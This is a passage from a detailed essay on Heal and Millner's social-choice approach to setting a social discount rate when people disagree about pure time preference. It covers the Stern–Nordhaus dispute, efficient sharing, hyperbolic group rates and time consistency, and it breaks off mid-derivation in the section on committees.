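# Heal and Millner on choosing a social discount rate when people disagree

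## The disagreement over discounting and Heal and Millner's proposal

Social discounting is the practice of giving future costs and benefits less weight than present ones when a government decides whether a project is worth its cost. Economists have argued for about a century over how fast the weight should fall. The argument matters most for climate policy, where people now alive bear the costs and most of the benefits go to people not yet born. Since 2013, the economists Geoffrey Heal (Columbia University) and Antony Millner (London School of Economics, later University of California, Santa Barbara) have proposed that the profession stop looking for the one correct rate and instead combine the competing rates using social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

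### Discounting welfare and discounting goods

Some public decisions have very long consequences. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, a review of the field, mention the Roman aqueduct at Segovia, which carried water for more than 1,800 years, and the Koeberg nuclear power station near Cape Town, whose spent fuel they say has a half-life of roughly 160,000 years. The warming from a pulse of carbon dioxide peaks after about ten years and a century later is still at 80% of its peak. To judge such decisions, an analyst has to add up effects that fall at different dates, which requires an exchange rate between dates. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) explains the arithmetic with a loan. At 3% interest, borrowing £100 today means repaying £103 in a year, so £103 next year has a present value of £100. The choice of rate hardly matters over one year but matters a great deal over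 a hundred, when £100 has a present value of about £37 at a rate of 1% and about £5 at 3%.

An analyst can discount either welfare or goods. The *pure rate of time preference*, δ, is the yearly rate at which welfare gets less weight because it comes later. The *social discount rate*, ρ, is the yearly rate at which a government marks down future goods and money. Someone who thinks everyone's welfare counts equally, whenever they live, can still discount goods, because people in the future will probably be richer and so get less out of an extra £100.

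The formula that links the two rates comes from discounted utilitarianism, the standard framework in climate economics. Let U(c) be the welfare that a person gets from consuming an amount c. Discounted utilitarianism ranks futures by adding up U(c)·e^(−δt) over all dates t. An extra unit of consumption at date t is then worth e^(−δt) times U′(c), the welfare that one more unit brings. Economists usually assume that U′(c) = c^(−η). If consumption per person grows at a steady rate g, a unit at date t is worth e^(−(δ+ηg)t) as much as a unit today, and so

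ρ = δ + ηg.

The growth rate g is a forecast. The elasticity η measures how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people get richer, and it also expresses aversion to inequality. Heal and Millner (2014), in *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, explain η with a leaky transfer, in which a rich person gives $1 to someone who consumes half as much and part of the dollar is lost on the way. The gift does good on balance if more than half of the dollar arrives when η = 1, or more than a quarter when η = 2.

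The Green Book, the British government's guide to project appraisal, uses δ = 1.5%, η = 1 and g = 2%, which gives ρ = 3.5% a year for effects less than 30 years away. Of this, 1.5 points come from δ. The other 2 points come from the government's expectation that people will be richer, and would disappear if growth stopped. Different ethical assumptions can produce similar rates. The economist Christian Gollier uses δ = 0 and η = 2, and his rate is within a quarter of a point of the British one.

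### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over δ followed the *Stern Review*, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government. Stern called for large, immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had long argued for a more gradual policy, replied within weeks. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), he found that Stern's recommendations depended decisively on a near-zero discount rate.

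Stern's δ is 0.1% a year and Nordhaus's is 1.5%. Welfare a hundred years from now therefore has about 90% of the weight of welfare today under Stern's value and about 22% under Nordhaus's. Heal and Millner write that this difference is largely why Stern's estimate of the social cost of carbon (the money value of the harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide) was more than ten times as high as Nordhaus's.

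Stern and Nordhaus also differed over η, which Stern first set at 1 and Nordhaus at 2. Stern's overall rate was 1.4%, which implies growth of 1.3%, and at that rate a dollar of climate damage a century away counts for 25 cents. With Nordhaus's δ it counts for 6 cents, and with his η as well it counts for less than 2. On this simple reckoning, δ accounts for only about half of the gap between their discount rates. Heal and Millner know that η matters, but they set it aside for most purposes, partly because including it makes the mathematics harder and partly because they think one can estimate it from income tax schedules and other evidence of how people treat inequality now.

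Nordhaus's approach leans towards taking the discount rate from financial markets, which might avoid the moral question. Millner and Heal doubt that this can work for the distant future. Market returns combine the effects of δ, η, expected growth and climate damage without separating them, and once a government taxes emissions, the right rate is no longer the one investors faced before the tax. Philosophers also object to using market rates, though Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, thinks they have refuted only three of the four reasons economists give for doing so.

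### The proposal

Heal and Millner have developed their alternative over a decade. In *Discounting under Disagreement* (2013), they showed that a group which shares a common resource efficiently will, in the long run, discount at the lowest rate among its members. Their 2014 climate paper applied the method to the social cost of carbon. *Resolving Intertemporal Conflicts* (2014), a working paper, compared efficient sharing with voting. Two journal articles followed. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (2018) examined whether a group whose members discount at different rates can keep to its plans, and *Discounting by committee* (2018) examined when a committee does better by voting. Millner and Heal published the review as a working paper in 2021 and in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2023.

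Heal and Millner call δ an "ethical primitive", a basic judgement about how much later welfare counts, which people bring to economic analysis and cannot derive from it. Reasonable people differ over δ, and in the 2014 paper Heal and Millner say that no value is objectively correct. An economist who runs a model on a single value has imposed a personal moral view on the result. Heal and Millner want the economist to represent the spread of views in society, with some weight for each. They note that Stern and Nordhaus both concede in print that other ethical positions are possible, yet each still uses a single preferred δ.

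People who agree on little else accept that science cannot settle the matter. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank in Washington, wrote in a critique of the social cost of carbon that only ethics can determine how much damage to future generations should matter to people. In their 2021 review, Millner and Heal describe three responses to the disagreement. The first is to give up, on the ground that some pair of δ and η will justify almost any policy and economics can therefore contribute little. The second is to insist that a single pair is right and that everyone who departs from it is mistaken. The third is to accept that the disagreement is in good faith and look for a fair way to combine the views. Millner and Heal consider giving up too pessimistic about what analysis and moral argument can do. Many writers on discounting take the second position, which is the one that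 Millner and Heal's own proposal has to beat.

### Is a positive δ simply a mistake?

Impartialists argue that when a person is born is an accident, so a sound theory of justice should not let it affect how much that person's welfare counts. The argument goes back to Henry Sidgwick in 1874 and Frank Ramsey in 1928, and the economist Roy Harrod called pure time preference "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion". Stern is also an impartialist, even though he discounts future welfare by 0.1% a year. That rate is an assumed yearly chance that humanity dies out, so he gives welfare a century away a weight of 90% only because that is the chance that anyone will be alive to enjoy it.

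Critics reply that impartiality would require too much sacrifice from the living. For example, a project might take away all of the present generation's welfare and bring a tiny benefit to each of the next T generations. If δ = 0, the project counts as worthwhile for some large enough T, however tiny the benefit. Nordhaus, quoted by the Cato Institute, gives a more concrete example in which scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will reduce world output by 0.01% every year from 2200 onward. He finds it absurd that, by the *Stern Review*'s test, removing the wrinkle would be worth giving up 15% of the world's consumption today, about $7 trillion.

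Millner and Heal add a model of an economy that lives off its capital. With η = 1, as δ approaches zero each generation saves nearly everything for the next, which does the same, so nobody ever enjoys the proceeds. With η = 2 and a 5% return, each generation saves 97.6% of the capital stock, which Millner and Heal still call excessively burdensome. A society that consumes the other 2.4% each year while earning about 5% on its capital is saving roughly half of its income, which is a heavy demand but less extreme than the 97.6% figure suggests.

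Treating all generations alike also faces a formal obstacle. Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete and continuous ranking of infinite futures can both treat all generations alike and prefer every change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. An impartialist may answer that humanity will not last forever. Millner and Heal reply that with δ = 0 the ranking can then depend heavily on the date at which the analyst stops counting, and nobody knows which date to choose.

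Millner and Heal do not think that any of this refutes impartiality. They see a conflict between two principles, which they take from Kenneth Arrow: moral rules should hold for everyone alike, and a person is not merely a means to the welfare of others. Pigou, Solow, Stern and Gollier are on one side, Arrow, Samuelson and Nordhaus are on the other, and Millner and Heal find it hard to believe that any of them has made an elementary error. That may be so, but the argument relies on the quality of the people involved. It does not answer an impartialist who accepts Arrow's second principle and limits what any generation must give up, but keeps δ at zero because such a limit does not make later welfare worth less. Stern also does not entirely accept that the disagreement is free of elementary errors. Stern (2014), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, complains of "serious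 analytical errors" in discussions of discounting, although the errors he lists concern the size of climate damage and the use of market data more than δ itself.

### Counting opinions

A separate worry is that Heal and Millner confuse what people believe with what is right. If most people cared nothing for their great-grandchildren, a survey showing this would not justify their indifference. Heal and Millner's reply draws on Amartya Sen's book *The Idea of Justice*. Sen holds that several incompatible principles can survive even the most thorough impartial criticism. He does not conclude that every view is acceptable, and he rejects the idea that each community is right by its own standards. People should first use argument to rule out the views that cannot withstand criticism, then use social choice as a fair way to decide among the rest.

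This is a good reply if some rates are actually removed, but Heal and Millner remove none in the 2014 paper. They weight each rate by the share of the population that holds it, whereas an impartialist would say that every positive δ should have been removed at the first stage. The rule for combining views is also open to moral dispute. Millner and Heal answer that arguing about such rules is different in kind from arguing about basic ethical principles, and that several rules lead to similar conclusions about the long run.

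It also matters what kind of opinion a view about δ is, and Heal and Millner have shifted on this. In 2013 they wrote that calling someone's discount rate incorrect is much like calling a preference for whisky over wine incorrect. A year later they compared δ to a view on the death penalty or abortion rights. Nobody has to defend a taste for whisky, and guests who prefer different drinks can each have their own. But people who oppose the death penalty think its supporters are wrong and give reasons, and the country still has to have one law. People can reasonably disagree in this way even if there is a right answer.

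The method of the two early papers suits differences in taste better than moral disagreements. Their imaginary planner gives impatient people more consumption early on and patient people more later, so that each gets a share to their liking. But if δ is a moral view about future generations, it is hard to see why holding it should entitle anyone to a larger share in a particular decade. By the time of the committee paper, Millner and Heal had settled on the moral reading. They treat δ there as a member's opinion about what society should do, distinct from the member's preferences over private consumption.

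Heal and Millner's proposal requires deciding whose opinions to count. Weighting opinions by share of the population suggests counting those of citizens, but the 2014 calculation gives Stern and Nordhaus half the weight each, and the committee paper relies on a survey of economists. Experts have met the arguments on both sides. They can also state a view on δ apart from their growth forecasts, which is useful because, as Millner and Heal point out, opinions about the overall rate ρ mix ethics with prediction. *Values in Time Discounting* (2017) finds the same mixture of facts and values in the methods of discounting themselves. Citizens might well report how impatient they are about their own money. But if δ is an ethical primitive, training in economics gives nobody a better claim to set it. And if experts deserve more weight because they have thought harder, some values of δ are better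 supported than others, which is hard to reconcile with comparing views on δ to preferences between whisky and wine.

Neither electorate includes future people, who have the most at stake. Millner and Heal acknowledge in the committee paper that future decision-makers have no voice in present debates, so the future counts only to the extent that present decision-makers care about it. An impartialist will object to this, as to a positive δ, because it makes how much people count depend on when they are born.

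## The theory of sharing: why the group's rate falls over time

In *Discounting under Disagreement*, Heal and Millner imagine a group that jointly owns a productive resource, such as a stock of capital or a fishery. Each member i discounts future welfare at a different constant rate δᵢ. A planner gives each member a fixed weight wᵢ, then chooses how much the group consumes each year and who gets it so as to maximize the weighted sum of members' lifetime welfare. The resulting plan is efficient, meaning that no other plan would make one member better off without making another worse off. Under this plan, the group's discount rate falls over time even though each member's rate is constant.

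### Dividing a fixed income

The idea predates Heal and Millner. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, studied a simpler case in which the group must divide a given income each year and cannot store any of it. In one of their examples, one person discounts at 20% a year and the other at 5%, and both care very little whether their consumption is steady (η = 0.1). The impatient person takes nearly everything for about the first nine years, and the patient person takes nearly everything afterwards.

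Suppose the group could give up some income in year 5 to have more in year 6. Almost all of that income belongs to the impatient person, so the planner should judge the offer using a discount rate close to 20%. For a similar offer between years 30 and 31, the planner should use a rate close to 5%.

In general, Gollier and Zeckhauser found that the group's rate is an average of its members' rates, each weighted by that member's tolerance for uneven consumption, T = −U′/U″. Economists usually assume that people become more tolerant as they get richer. If so, the group's rate falls over time, because patient members consume more as time passes, which raises their tolerance and gives their low rates more weight.

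### Letting the group save

A group that manages capital or a fishery also has to choose how much to consume in total. In Heal and Millner's model, the stock S grows by F(S) a year and shrinks by whatever the members consume. The return on an extra unit of stock is F′(S), which falls as the stock grows. Under an efficient plan, a member's consumption rises while this return is above δᵢ and falls once it is below. The model can show how much a divided group should save and how large its stock eventually becomes, questions that don't arise when income is fixed.

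For the utility function that economists use most, however, saving turns out not to affect the group's δ at all. Suppose all members have the same iso-elastic utility function, so that U′(c) = c^(−η) with the same constant η. In year t the planner has a total C(t) to divide. One more unit for member i adds wᵢe^(−δᵢt)cᵢ^(−η) to the planner's sum. If this were higher for one member than for another, the planner could do better by moving some consumption between them. At the best division it must therefore equal a common value λ for everyone:

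wᵢe^(−δᵢt) · cᵢ^(−η) = λ, which gives cᵢ = (wᵢe^(−δᵢt)/λ)^(1/η).

The members' consumption has to add up to C(t). Dividing cᵢ by the total removes λ and leaves member i's share:

sᵢ(t) = (wᵢe^(−δᵢt))^(1/η) / Σ(wᵢe^(−δᵢt))^(1/η).

The same adding-up condition gives λ = β(t)·C(t)^(−η), where β(t) = [Σ(wᵢe^(−δᵢt))^(1/η)]^η. The group therefore values an extra unit of consumption as a single person would who had the same η and the discount factor β(t). The group's pure rate of time preference, δ*(t), is the proportional rate at which β(t) falls each year:

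δ*(t) = Σδᵢ(wᵢe^(−δᵢt))^(1/η) / Σ(wᵢe^(−δᵢt))^(1/η) = Σsᵢ(t)δᵢ.

The group's rate is the average of its members' rates, weighted by each member's share of consumption. The formula contains neither C(t) nor F(S), so it holds however fast the resource grows.

The shares also explain why the rate falls. Member i's share changes by sᵢ(δ* − δᵢ)/η a year, so it grows if the member is more patient than the group and shrinks otherwise. Putting this into the average gives

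dδ*/dt = −(variance of the members' rates)/η,

where the variance also counts members by their shares. The group's rate keeps falling as long as members with different rates are still consuming. It falls more slowly when η is high, because people who strongly dislike uneven consumption get less out of trading early consumption for late.

### Two people, 500 years

Take one person with Stern's δ of 0.1% and another with Nordhaus's 1.5%, give them equal weight, and set η = 2.

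| Year | Group's rate δ* | Patient person's share of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.56% | 67% |
| 200 | 0.38% | 80% |
| 500 | 0.14% | 97% |

With η = 1 the same changes happen twice as fast, and the group's rate is already down to 0.38% after a century.

With equal weights, the impatient person never gets more than half of the consumption, even at the start. Gollier and Zeckhauser's two-person example gives a different pattern because they set each person's weight in proportion to that person's δ. One argument for this is that, at a constant level of welfare, lifetime welfare is 15 times as large at a δ of 0.1% as at 1.5%, and weights proportional to δ cancel the difference. If the planner used them here, the impatient person would start with 79% of consumption and the group's rate at year 100 would be 1.02%, nearly twice the figure in the table. The rate would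 still tend to 0.1%, but the weights matter for the first century or two.

The calculation also relies on everyone having the same η. When members differ in η as well as δ, the group's rate can depend on how rich the group is. Gollier and Zeckhauser pair a patient person whose η is 1 with an impatient person whose η is 10, and find that the pair's rate is lower at every date if their income is higher.

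### The most patient member ends up with everything

The group's rate tends to the lowest rate among its members because the most patient member's share of consumption tends to 100%. Heal and Millner's Proposition 1 extends this to members with different utility functions, assuming that the return F′(S) can fall as low as the lowest δ in the group. The economy then has only one steady state with a positive stock, where the return equals that lowest δ. This is because in a steady state, the consumption of a member whose δ is below the return would grow forever, which a constant stock cannot support, while the consumption of a member whose δ is above the return falls toward zero. Only a member whose δ equals the return can have constant consumption, and that has to be the most patient one.

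In the two-person example, the group keeps building up its stock until an extra unit earns only 0.1% a year. The impatient person would have stopped at 1.5%, and gets none of the consumption that the larger stock provides. Heal and Millner compare this result with Becker's *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980), in which the most patient household also ends up better off than the others in the long run, but through competitive markets rather than a planner.

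This is a serious drawback of efficient sharing, although a shrinking share need not mean shrinking consumption. In the two-person example, the impatient person's consumption grows more slowly than the total, and the gap between the two growth rates widens towards 0.7 percentage points a year. If technical progress made total consumption grow by 2% a year indefinitely, the impatient person's consumption would keep rising even as their share shrank. In Heal and Millner's steady state, total consumption is constant, so the impatient person's consumption falls towards zero.

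It is also unclear who loses under the plan. No one lives for 500 years, so the "members" have to be something like family lines that pass on their δ. The people who enjoyed the impatient line's early consumption are long dead by the time their descendants live on 3% of the total. Those descendants might well want to reopen the plan, but the results here assume the planner can commit to it.

### Two ways to represent a group

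Economists often represent a group by one imaginary person, the representative agent, whose preferences stand for everyone's. Heal and Millner distinguish two ways to construct this person. A *welfare-equivalent* representative gets the same welfare from any total consumption as the group gets when it divides that total efficiently. This person's δ is Gollier and Zeckhauser's average. A *policy-equivalent* representative only has to consume and save the same total amounts as the group each year.

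With a shared iso-elastic utility function, δ*(t) serves for both. For any other utility function, the welfare-equivalent person's tastes usually mix time and consumption in a way that is hard to interpret. Heal and Millner can instead choose a policy-equivalent person who has the members' own utility function and differs from them only in δ. All of the disagreement then shows up in one changing rate, which is

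δ*(t) = (1 − X)·F′(S) + X·δᵛ(t).

Here δᵛ is the welfare-equivalent rate, and X is the sum of the members' tolerances for uneven consumption divided by the tolerance of one person who consumes the group's total.

The policy-equivalent rate can be higher than any member's own rate. In Heal and Millner's growth example, half of the weight is on people with a δ of 4% and half on people with a δ of 2%. Output is S^0.3, where S is the capital stock, which starts at 2 and wears out by 10% a year. Tolerance is T(c) = c², so η falls as people get richer. The two sides consume the same amount at year 0, which makes δᵛ 3% and X one half. The return on capital is about 8.5%, so the policy-equivalent rate is about 5.7%.

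Nobody in the group thinks that society should discount welfare at 5.7%. The number is high because, with T(c) = c², one person consuming the whole total would be twice as tolerant of uneven consumption as the members are together. At a return of 8.5%, that person would put off more consumption than the group does, so Heal and Millner have to make the representative more impatient to match the group's saving. They also show that every policy-equivalent representative implies the same discount rate for goods, so the choice of representative doesn't affect whether a small project passes. But δ* in this case depends partly on the return on capital, and an analyst should not report it as a summary of the group's ethical views.

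Proposition 2 shows that the policy-equivalent rate falls steadily if tolerance T increases with consumption at a rate that does not slow down, T/T′ is convex, and the stock starts below its steady state. Under these conditions, the policy-equivalent rate is at least as high as the welfare-equivalent rate. For a resource that does not grow, such as an oil field, the policy-equivalent rate also falls steadily, but it is never higher than the welfare-equivalent rate. By Proposition 1, all these rates converge on the lowest δ in the group whenever the steady state exists.

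### A large population and hyperbolic discounting

For a large population with a shared iso-elastic utility function, Heal and Millner borrow an assumption from the economist Martin Weitzman, who averaged the discount rates that experts recommended. They suppose that members' rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve that allows no negative rates and has a long tail of high ones. If the rates have mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes

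δ*(t) = [μ + (σ²/μ)(η − 1)] / (1 + σ²t/μ),

provided that η is at least 1 − μ²/σ². For smaller η the group's rate is zero.

Time appears only in the denominator, which makes this a *hyperbolic* discount rate. Behavioural economists use such rates to describe people who are impatient about short delays and patient about long ones, and they usually treat the pattern as a weakness. In this model, each member discounts at a constant rate, and the pattern comes entirely from efficient sharing among them. Heal and Millner conclude that a government could have good reason to discount this way.

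Heal and Millner illustrate the formula with a mean of 2% and η = 2. The group's rate starts at 2.5% if the standard deviation of members' rates is 1 percentage point, at 4% if it is 2 points and at 6.5% if it is 3. All three curves pass through 2% at year 50, and by year 100 their order has reversed, with rates of 1.7%, 1.3% and 1.2% respectively. More disagreement therefore appears to make the group more impatient for the first 50 years and more patient after that. The different starting rates are odd, since the mean is 2% in every case and sharing has had no time to change anything at year 0.

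### When everyone shares the same consumption

People with different moral views about δ still live in the same economy and the same climate, so a natural check on the formula is to suppose that everyone judges a single common stream of consumption, C(t). The planner's sum for year t is then

Σwᵢe^(−δᵢt)U(C(t)) = U(C(t)) · Σwᵢe^(−δᵢt).

The group's discount factor is just the average of the members' discount factors, and its rate is

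Σδᵢwᵢe^(−δᵢt) / Σwᵢe^(−δᵢt).

This is Heal and Millner's formula with η set to 1, whatever the true η is. For the equally weighted Stern and Nordhaus rates, it gives 0.38% at year 100, 0.18% at year 200 and 0.10% at year 500. If the true η is 2, the original formula makes the rate fall too slowly for a common stream.

No one ends up with nothing in this version, and the impatient opinion keeps more influence than the falling rate suggests. The patient person gives welfare 500 years away a weight of 61% and the impatient person gives it almost none, so the group gives it about 30%. The low rate at year 500 applies to choices between one distant year and the next. In any choice between the distant future and today, the impatient opinion still halves the weight that the patient person would give the future.

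Heal and Millner cite a 2000 model by Chuan-Zhong Li and Karl-Gustaf Löfgren in which consumption is a public good, and say that their own model differs because the planner can give different people different amounts. Nocetti, Jouini and Napp (2008), in *Properties of the Social Discount Rate in a Benthamite Framework*, derived the η = 1 formula differently, using a planner who splits a project's benefits equally and adds up what each person's share is worth to that person today. In their example, a project pays $100 each in 50 years to Patience, who discounts at 1%, and Impatience, who discounts at 10%. Discounting the $200 at the average rate of 5.5% gives a present value of $12.80. Adding up their separate valuations gives about $62, nearly all of it from Patience. Nocetti and colleagues proved that for any bounded spread of rates, the social rate falls over time, stays below the average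 and tends to the lowest rate.

### Counting people

In the 2014 climate paper, Heal and Millner set each weight wᵢ equal to the proportion of people who hold the rate δᵢ, "to ensure equal treatment". Suppose that 75% of people have a δ of 1.5% and 25% have a δ of 0.1%, with η = 2. At year 0 nobody has discounted anything, so equal treatment should give everyone the same consumption and split the total 75/25. But with η = 2, the formula divides consumption in proportion to the square roots of the weights, which gives a 63/37 split. Each person in the minority gets 73% more than each person in the majority because fewer people share their opinion.

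The trouble is that the formula counts each group of like-minded people as one consumer. Doubling a consumer's weight does not double that consumer's share when η is above 1, because extra consumption is worth less and less to someone who already has a lot. The remedy is to give every person the same weight and add up over people. If nᵢ is the proportion of people with rate δᵢ, the group's rate becomes

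δ*(t) = Σδᵢnᵢe^(−δᵢt/η) / Σnᵢe^(−δᵢt/η).

This is the original formula with wᵢ = nᵢ^η. In the 75/25 example, its rate starts at 1.15%, the true average, and falls to 0.94% by year 100. The original formula's rate starts at 0.99% and falls to 0.75%. The two formulas give the same rate if η = 1 or if all the groups are the same size, so the table for Stern and Nordhaus doesn't change. Gollier and Zeckhauser already count each person individually.

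Counting people individually also removes the oddity in the gamma case, where the group's rate becomes

δ*(t) = μ / (1 + σ²t/(ημ)).

The rate is still hyperbolic, but it now starts at the 2% mean however much people disagree, and more disagreement lowers it at every later date. This agrees with an example from Nocetti and colleagues, who compare two populations with the same average rate of 4%. The first is split equally between 2%, 4% and 6%. In the second, 80% of people are at 4%, 10% are at 2% and 10% are at 6%. After 50 years, their formula gives a rate of 2.8% for the first population and 3.6% for the second.

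## The theory of keeping to a plan: consistency, committees and votes

A planner who shares a resource efficiently will want to change the plan later. In the two-person example with Stern's and Nordhaus's rates, the plan made in year 0 gives the patient person 67% of consumption in year 100. If the planner makes a new plan in year 100, again with equal weights, the patient person gets only 50% and the group's rate rises back to 0.80%.

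Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that this difficulty is general. They consider people who all consume the same stream but discount it at different constant rates. Any ranking for the group is time inconsistent if it does not copy one member's ranking and is efficient, meaning that the group prefers one stream to another whenever every member does. Jackson and Yariv also proved that voting between whole streams does not help, because the group can prefer one stream to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

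The theorem on inconsistency follows almost directly from an older result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans. A group that is time consistent in Jackson and Yariv's sense must discount at a single constant rate, but if a group averages its members' different discount factors, its rate falls over time.

### Why members might refuse to change the plan

In 2013, Heal and Millner accepted that efficient plans are time inconsistent, and they saw problems both with letting the planner revise the plan and with forbidding it. Revision gives impatient members much more than the group agreed to, which rewards impatience and penalizes patience. Without revision, the preferences of year 0 determine the plan for every later date, and it is not obvious why year 0 should be special.

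They replied that an efficient plan is at least *renegotiation-proof*, meaning that at no later date can the group find a change that makes one member better off and nobody worse off. To see why, suppose someone proposes such a change in year 50. Each member discounts at a constant rate, so each ranks plans for the years after 50 the same way in year 0 as in year 50. The group could therefore have chosen in year 0 to follow the original plan until year 50 and the new one afterwards. This would have been better for one member and no worse for the rest, which is impossible if the original plan was efficient.

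Any change therefore makes someone worse off, and that person can block it if changes need everyone's consent. In the example, the patient person would refuse to go back to 50% in year 100.

This reply relies heavily on the rule of unanimous consent, which few governments follow. A majority, or a planner with the power to reallocate, could still overturn the plan. The proof also uses only efficiency, so a plan that gives almost everything to one member is as renegotiation-proof as a fair one. And over a century, the veto passes to people who did not make the agreement.

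### Consistency without invariance

Millner and Heal gave a stronger reply in their 2018 article on time consistency and time invariance, where they argue that the theorem runs separate requirements together. Let c and c′ be two possible futures, and let x be what the group consumes this year. Consider three statements:

- **A:** Today, the group prefers x followed by c to x followed by c′.
- **B:** Today, the group prefers c to c′.
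- **C:** Next year, after consuming x, the group prefers c to c′.

*Stationarity* means that the group's ranking of two plans today stays the same if both are delayed by a year. *Time consistency* means that next year the group still wants what it planned today. *Time invariance* means that the group uses the same ranking every year, with dates counted from that year. Any two of these properties imply the third. For example, under stationarity, the group ranks plans that start next year as it would if they started now. Under time invariance, it will rank them the same way when next year comes, so it is time consistent.

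Koopmans's result implies that a group that gives weight to different discount rates cannot be stationary, so it can keep time consistency or time invariance, but not both. Jackson and Yariv assume time invariance, meaning that the group ranks futures in the same way every year, so their group must be time-inconsistent. This assumption is easy to miss because it makes no difference for one person with a constant discount rate, who has all three properties.

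To stay consistent, the planner has to change the members' weights over time. In year 0, the planner gives member i's welfare in year τ + t a weight of wᵢe^(−δᵢ(τ+t)), which is wᵢe^(−δᵢτ) times e^(−δᵢt). A planner who reconsiders in year τ will agree with this if member i's weight is by then

wᵢ(τ) = wᵢe^(−δᵢτ) / Σwⱼe^(−δⱼτ).

Each person's weight shrinks at that person's own discount rate, and the planner then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If one person has a δ of 1%, another has a δ of 5%, and they start with equal weights, then after ten years the weights have shrunk to about 90% and 61% of their starting values. Rescaled, they are roughly 60/40. After fifty years they are 88/12.

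This may be less unfair to the impatient person than it looks, because Millner and Heal show that it leads to the same decisions as keeping the weights constant and applying them to each person's welfare over a whole lifetime, as that person judged it in year 0. The planner cannot change past welfare, so past welfare does not affect the decision. No one can tell from people's choices whether their welfare includes what they enjoyed in the past.

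Millner and Heal originally claimed that, when at least two members have different rates, a weighted sum is time consistent only if the weights follow this formula. Ma (2023), in a correction to the article, showed by an example that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Assuming that all the members have different rates is one way to make it necessary. Otherwise, two members could have the same rate and the same utility function, and the planner could move weight between them without changing any decision. The correction does not weaken the reply to Jackson and Yariv, which depends only on the condition being sufficient.

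### The twins and the oil deposit

Whether a group should give up invariance depends on who its members are. In Millner and Heal's first example, Ada and Bertha are identical twins with the same wealth who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A time-consistent planner gives each of them half and never has to revise the division.

A time-invariant planner also gives each of them half, but returns ten years later and finds that Ada has spent more of hers. Because this planner ignores the past, it takes some of Bertha's savings to make the sisters' holdings equal again. Suppose Ada's δ is 5% and Bertha's is 1%, and each spends that fraction of her money every year, as a person with logarithmic utility and no fixed horizon would. After ten years Bertha holds about 60% of what is left, the same as her weight under the formula above, and the time-invariant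 planner takes about a sixth of her money to equalize their holdings.

Millner and Heal expect most people to think that Ada should take responsibility for her spending. They seem right, though fewer people would agree if Ada were now destitute. Even when everyone has the same time preferences, time consistency and efficiency conflict with a duty to reduce inequality regardless of the past, as Miyagishima (2023) showed in *Time-consistent fair social choice*.

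In the other example, a nation finds an oil deposit large enough to pay for public goods for generations. Some citizens are Avaricious and favour a high discount rate between generations, while others are Benevolent and favour a low one. In each period, the living citizens decide how much oil to extract. An ideal planner who added up the lifetime welfare of everyone who will ever live would be time consistent, but the living would have to set aside their own views about how much later generations matter. Millner and Heal think it more likely that each generation will weigh its own members' opinions. If the mix of opinions stays the same, so does the way the nation ranks its options, and its decisions are time invariant but not time consistent.

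Climate policy is much more like the oil deposit than the inheritance. With rates of 1% and 5%, staying consistent would require the government in year 50 to give Benevolent citizens 88% of the weight, even if they were still only half the population. The Avaricious half would have no reason to accept this, since they were not alive to enjoy the early consumption. The 2018 reply therefore works well for families and business partners, but it does not remove the problem for climate policy, which led Heal and Millner to study discounting.

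### The laboratory and the household

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, asked subjects to act as planners, choosing between streams of consumption for a group whose members had different discount factors set by the experimenters. For example, a subject might choose between 105 in the first period and 160 in the second, and also between the same amounts one period later. Three quarters of the subjects showed a present bias, meaning they were less willing to wait when the earlier payment was immediate. Jackson and Yariv classed fewer than 2% as time consistent. About a third chose as if simply adding up the members' welfare, and the rest also seemed to care how it was distributed.

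A planner who adds up members' welfare will show this bias without making any mistake. Suppose one member discounts welfare to 90% for each period of delay, another discounts it to 40%, and welfare is proportional to the payment. If the planner weights the two members equally, 105 now is worth 105 and 160 next period is worth 104, so the planner takes the 105. If both payments are delayed by one more period, the 105 is worth about 68 and the 160 about 78, so the planner waits for the 160.

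According to Millner and Heal, this pattern shows only that the planner's ranking is not stationary. To test time consistency, the experimenters would have to let a period pass and then ask the planner to choose again. A planner who still used equal weights would switch to the 105, while one who had adjusted the weights to 69/31, as the formula requires, would value the 160 at 119 and stick with it. The experimenters asked only one-off questions, which both planners would answer the same way. Millner and Heal are right about this, but the experiment doesn't support them either, because nobody knows what the subjects would have chosen a period later.

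Heal and Millner's evidence that real groups are consistent comes from *Consume Now or Later?* (Adams, Cherchye, De Rock and Verriest, 2014), which tested whether models of joint decision-making could explain household spending. Adams and co-authors strongly rejected a model in which all members of a household discount at the same rate and keep the same weights. A model in which members have different rates and share efficiently over time fitted the data much better. They concluded, however, that differences between members' discount rates make households time inconsistent.

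Millner and Heal draw the opposite conclusion from the same result. In the model that fitted, the members' weights change exactly as time consistency requires, so the households behave like a planner who counts each member's lifetime welfare. The disagreement is mostly about what "time consistent" means, and on the usual meaning, that people keep to their plans, Millner and Heal have the better case. But the good fit is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model with a shared rate is a special case of the model with different rates, which therefore could not have fitted worse.

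### Committees that average and committees that vote

In *Discounting by committee*, Millner and Heal consider the harder case where different people decide at each date. A public asset S earns a constant return. A new committee meets at every moment and decides only that moment's consumption. The members disagree about δ but share η, and the mix of opinions never changes.

One option is for each committee to maximize a weighted sum of its members' valuations, knowing that later committees will do the same with the original weights. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), it is fairly easy to work out what happens. Suppose that every later committee consumes a fixed fraction of the asset. If the present committee consumes C, one more unit adds 1/C to welfare now. It also makes the asset smaller by a fraction 1/S, which lowers consumption by the same fraction, and welfare by 1/S, at every later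 date. To member i, this loss is worth (1/S)/δᵢ. The committee should therefore consume until 1/C = (1/S)·Σ(wᵢ/δᵢ). A single person with logarithmic utility would consume δS, so the committees act like one person whose rate is

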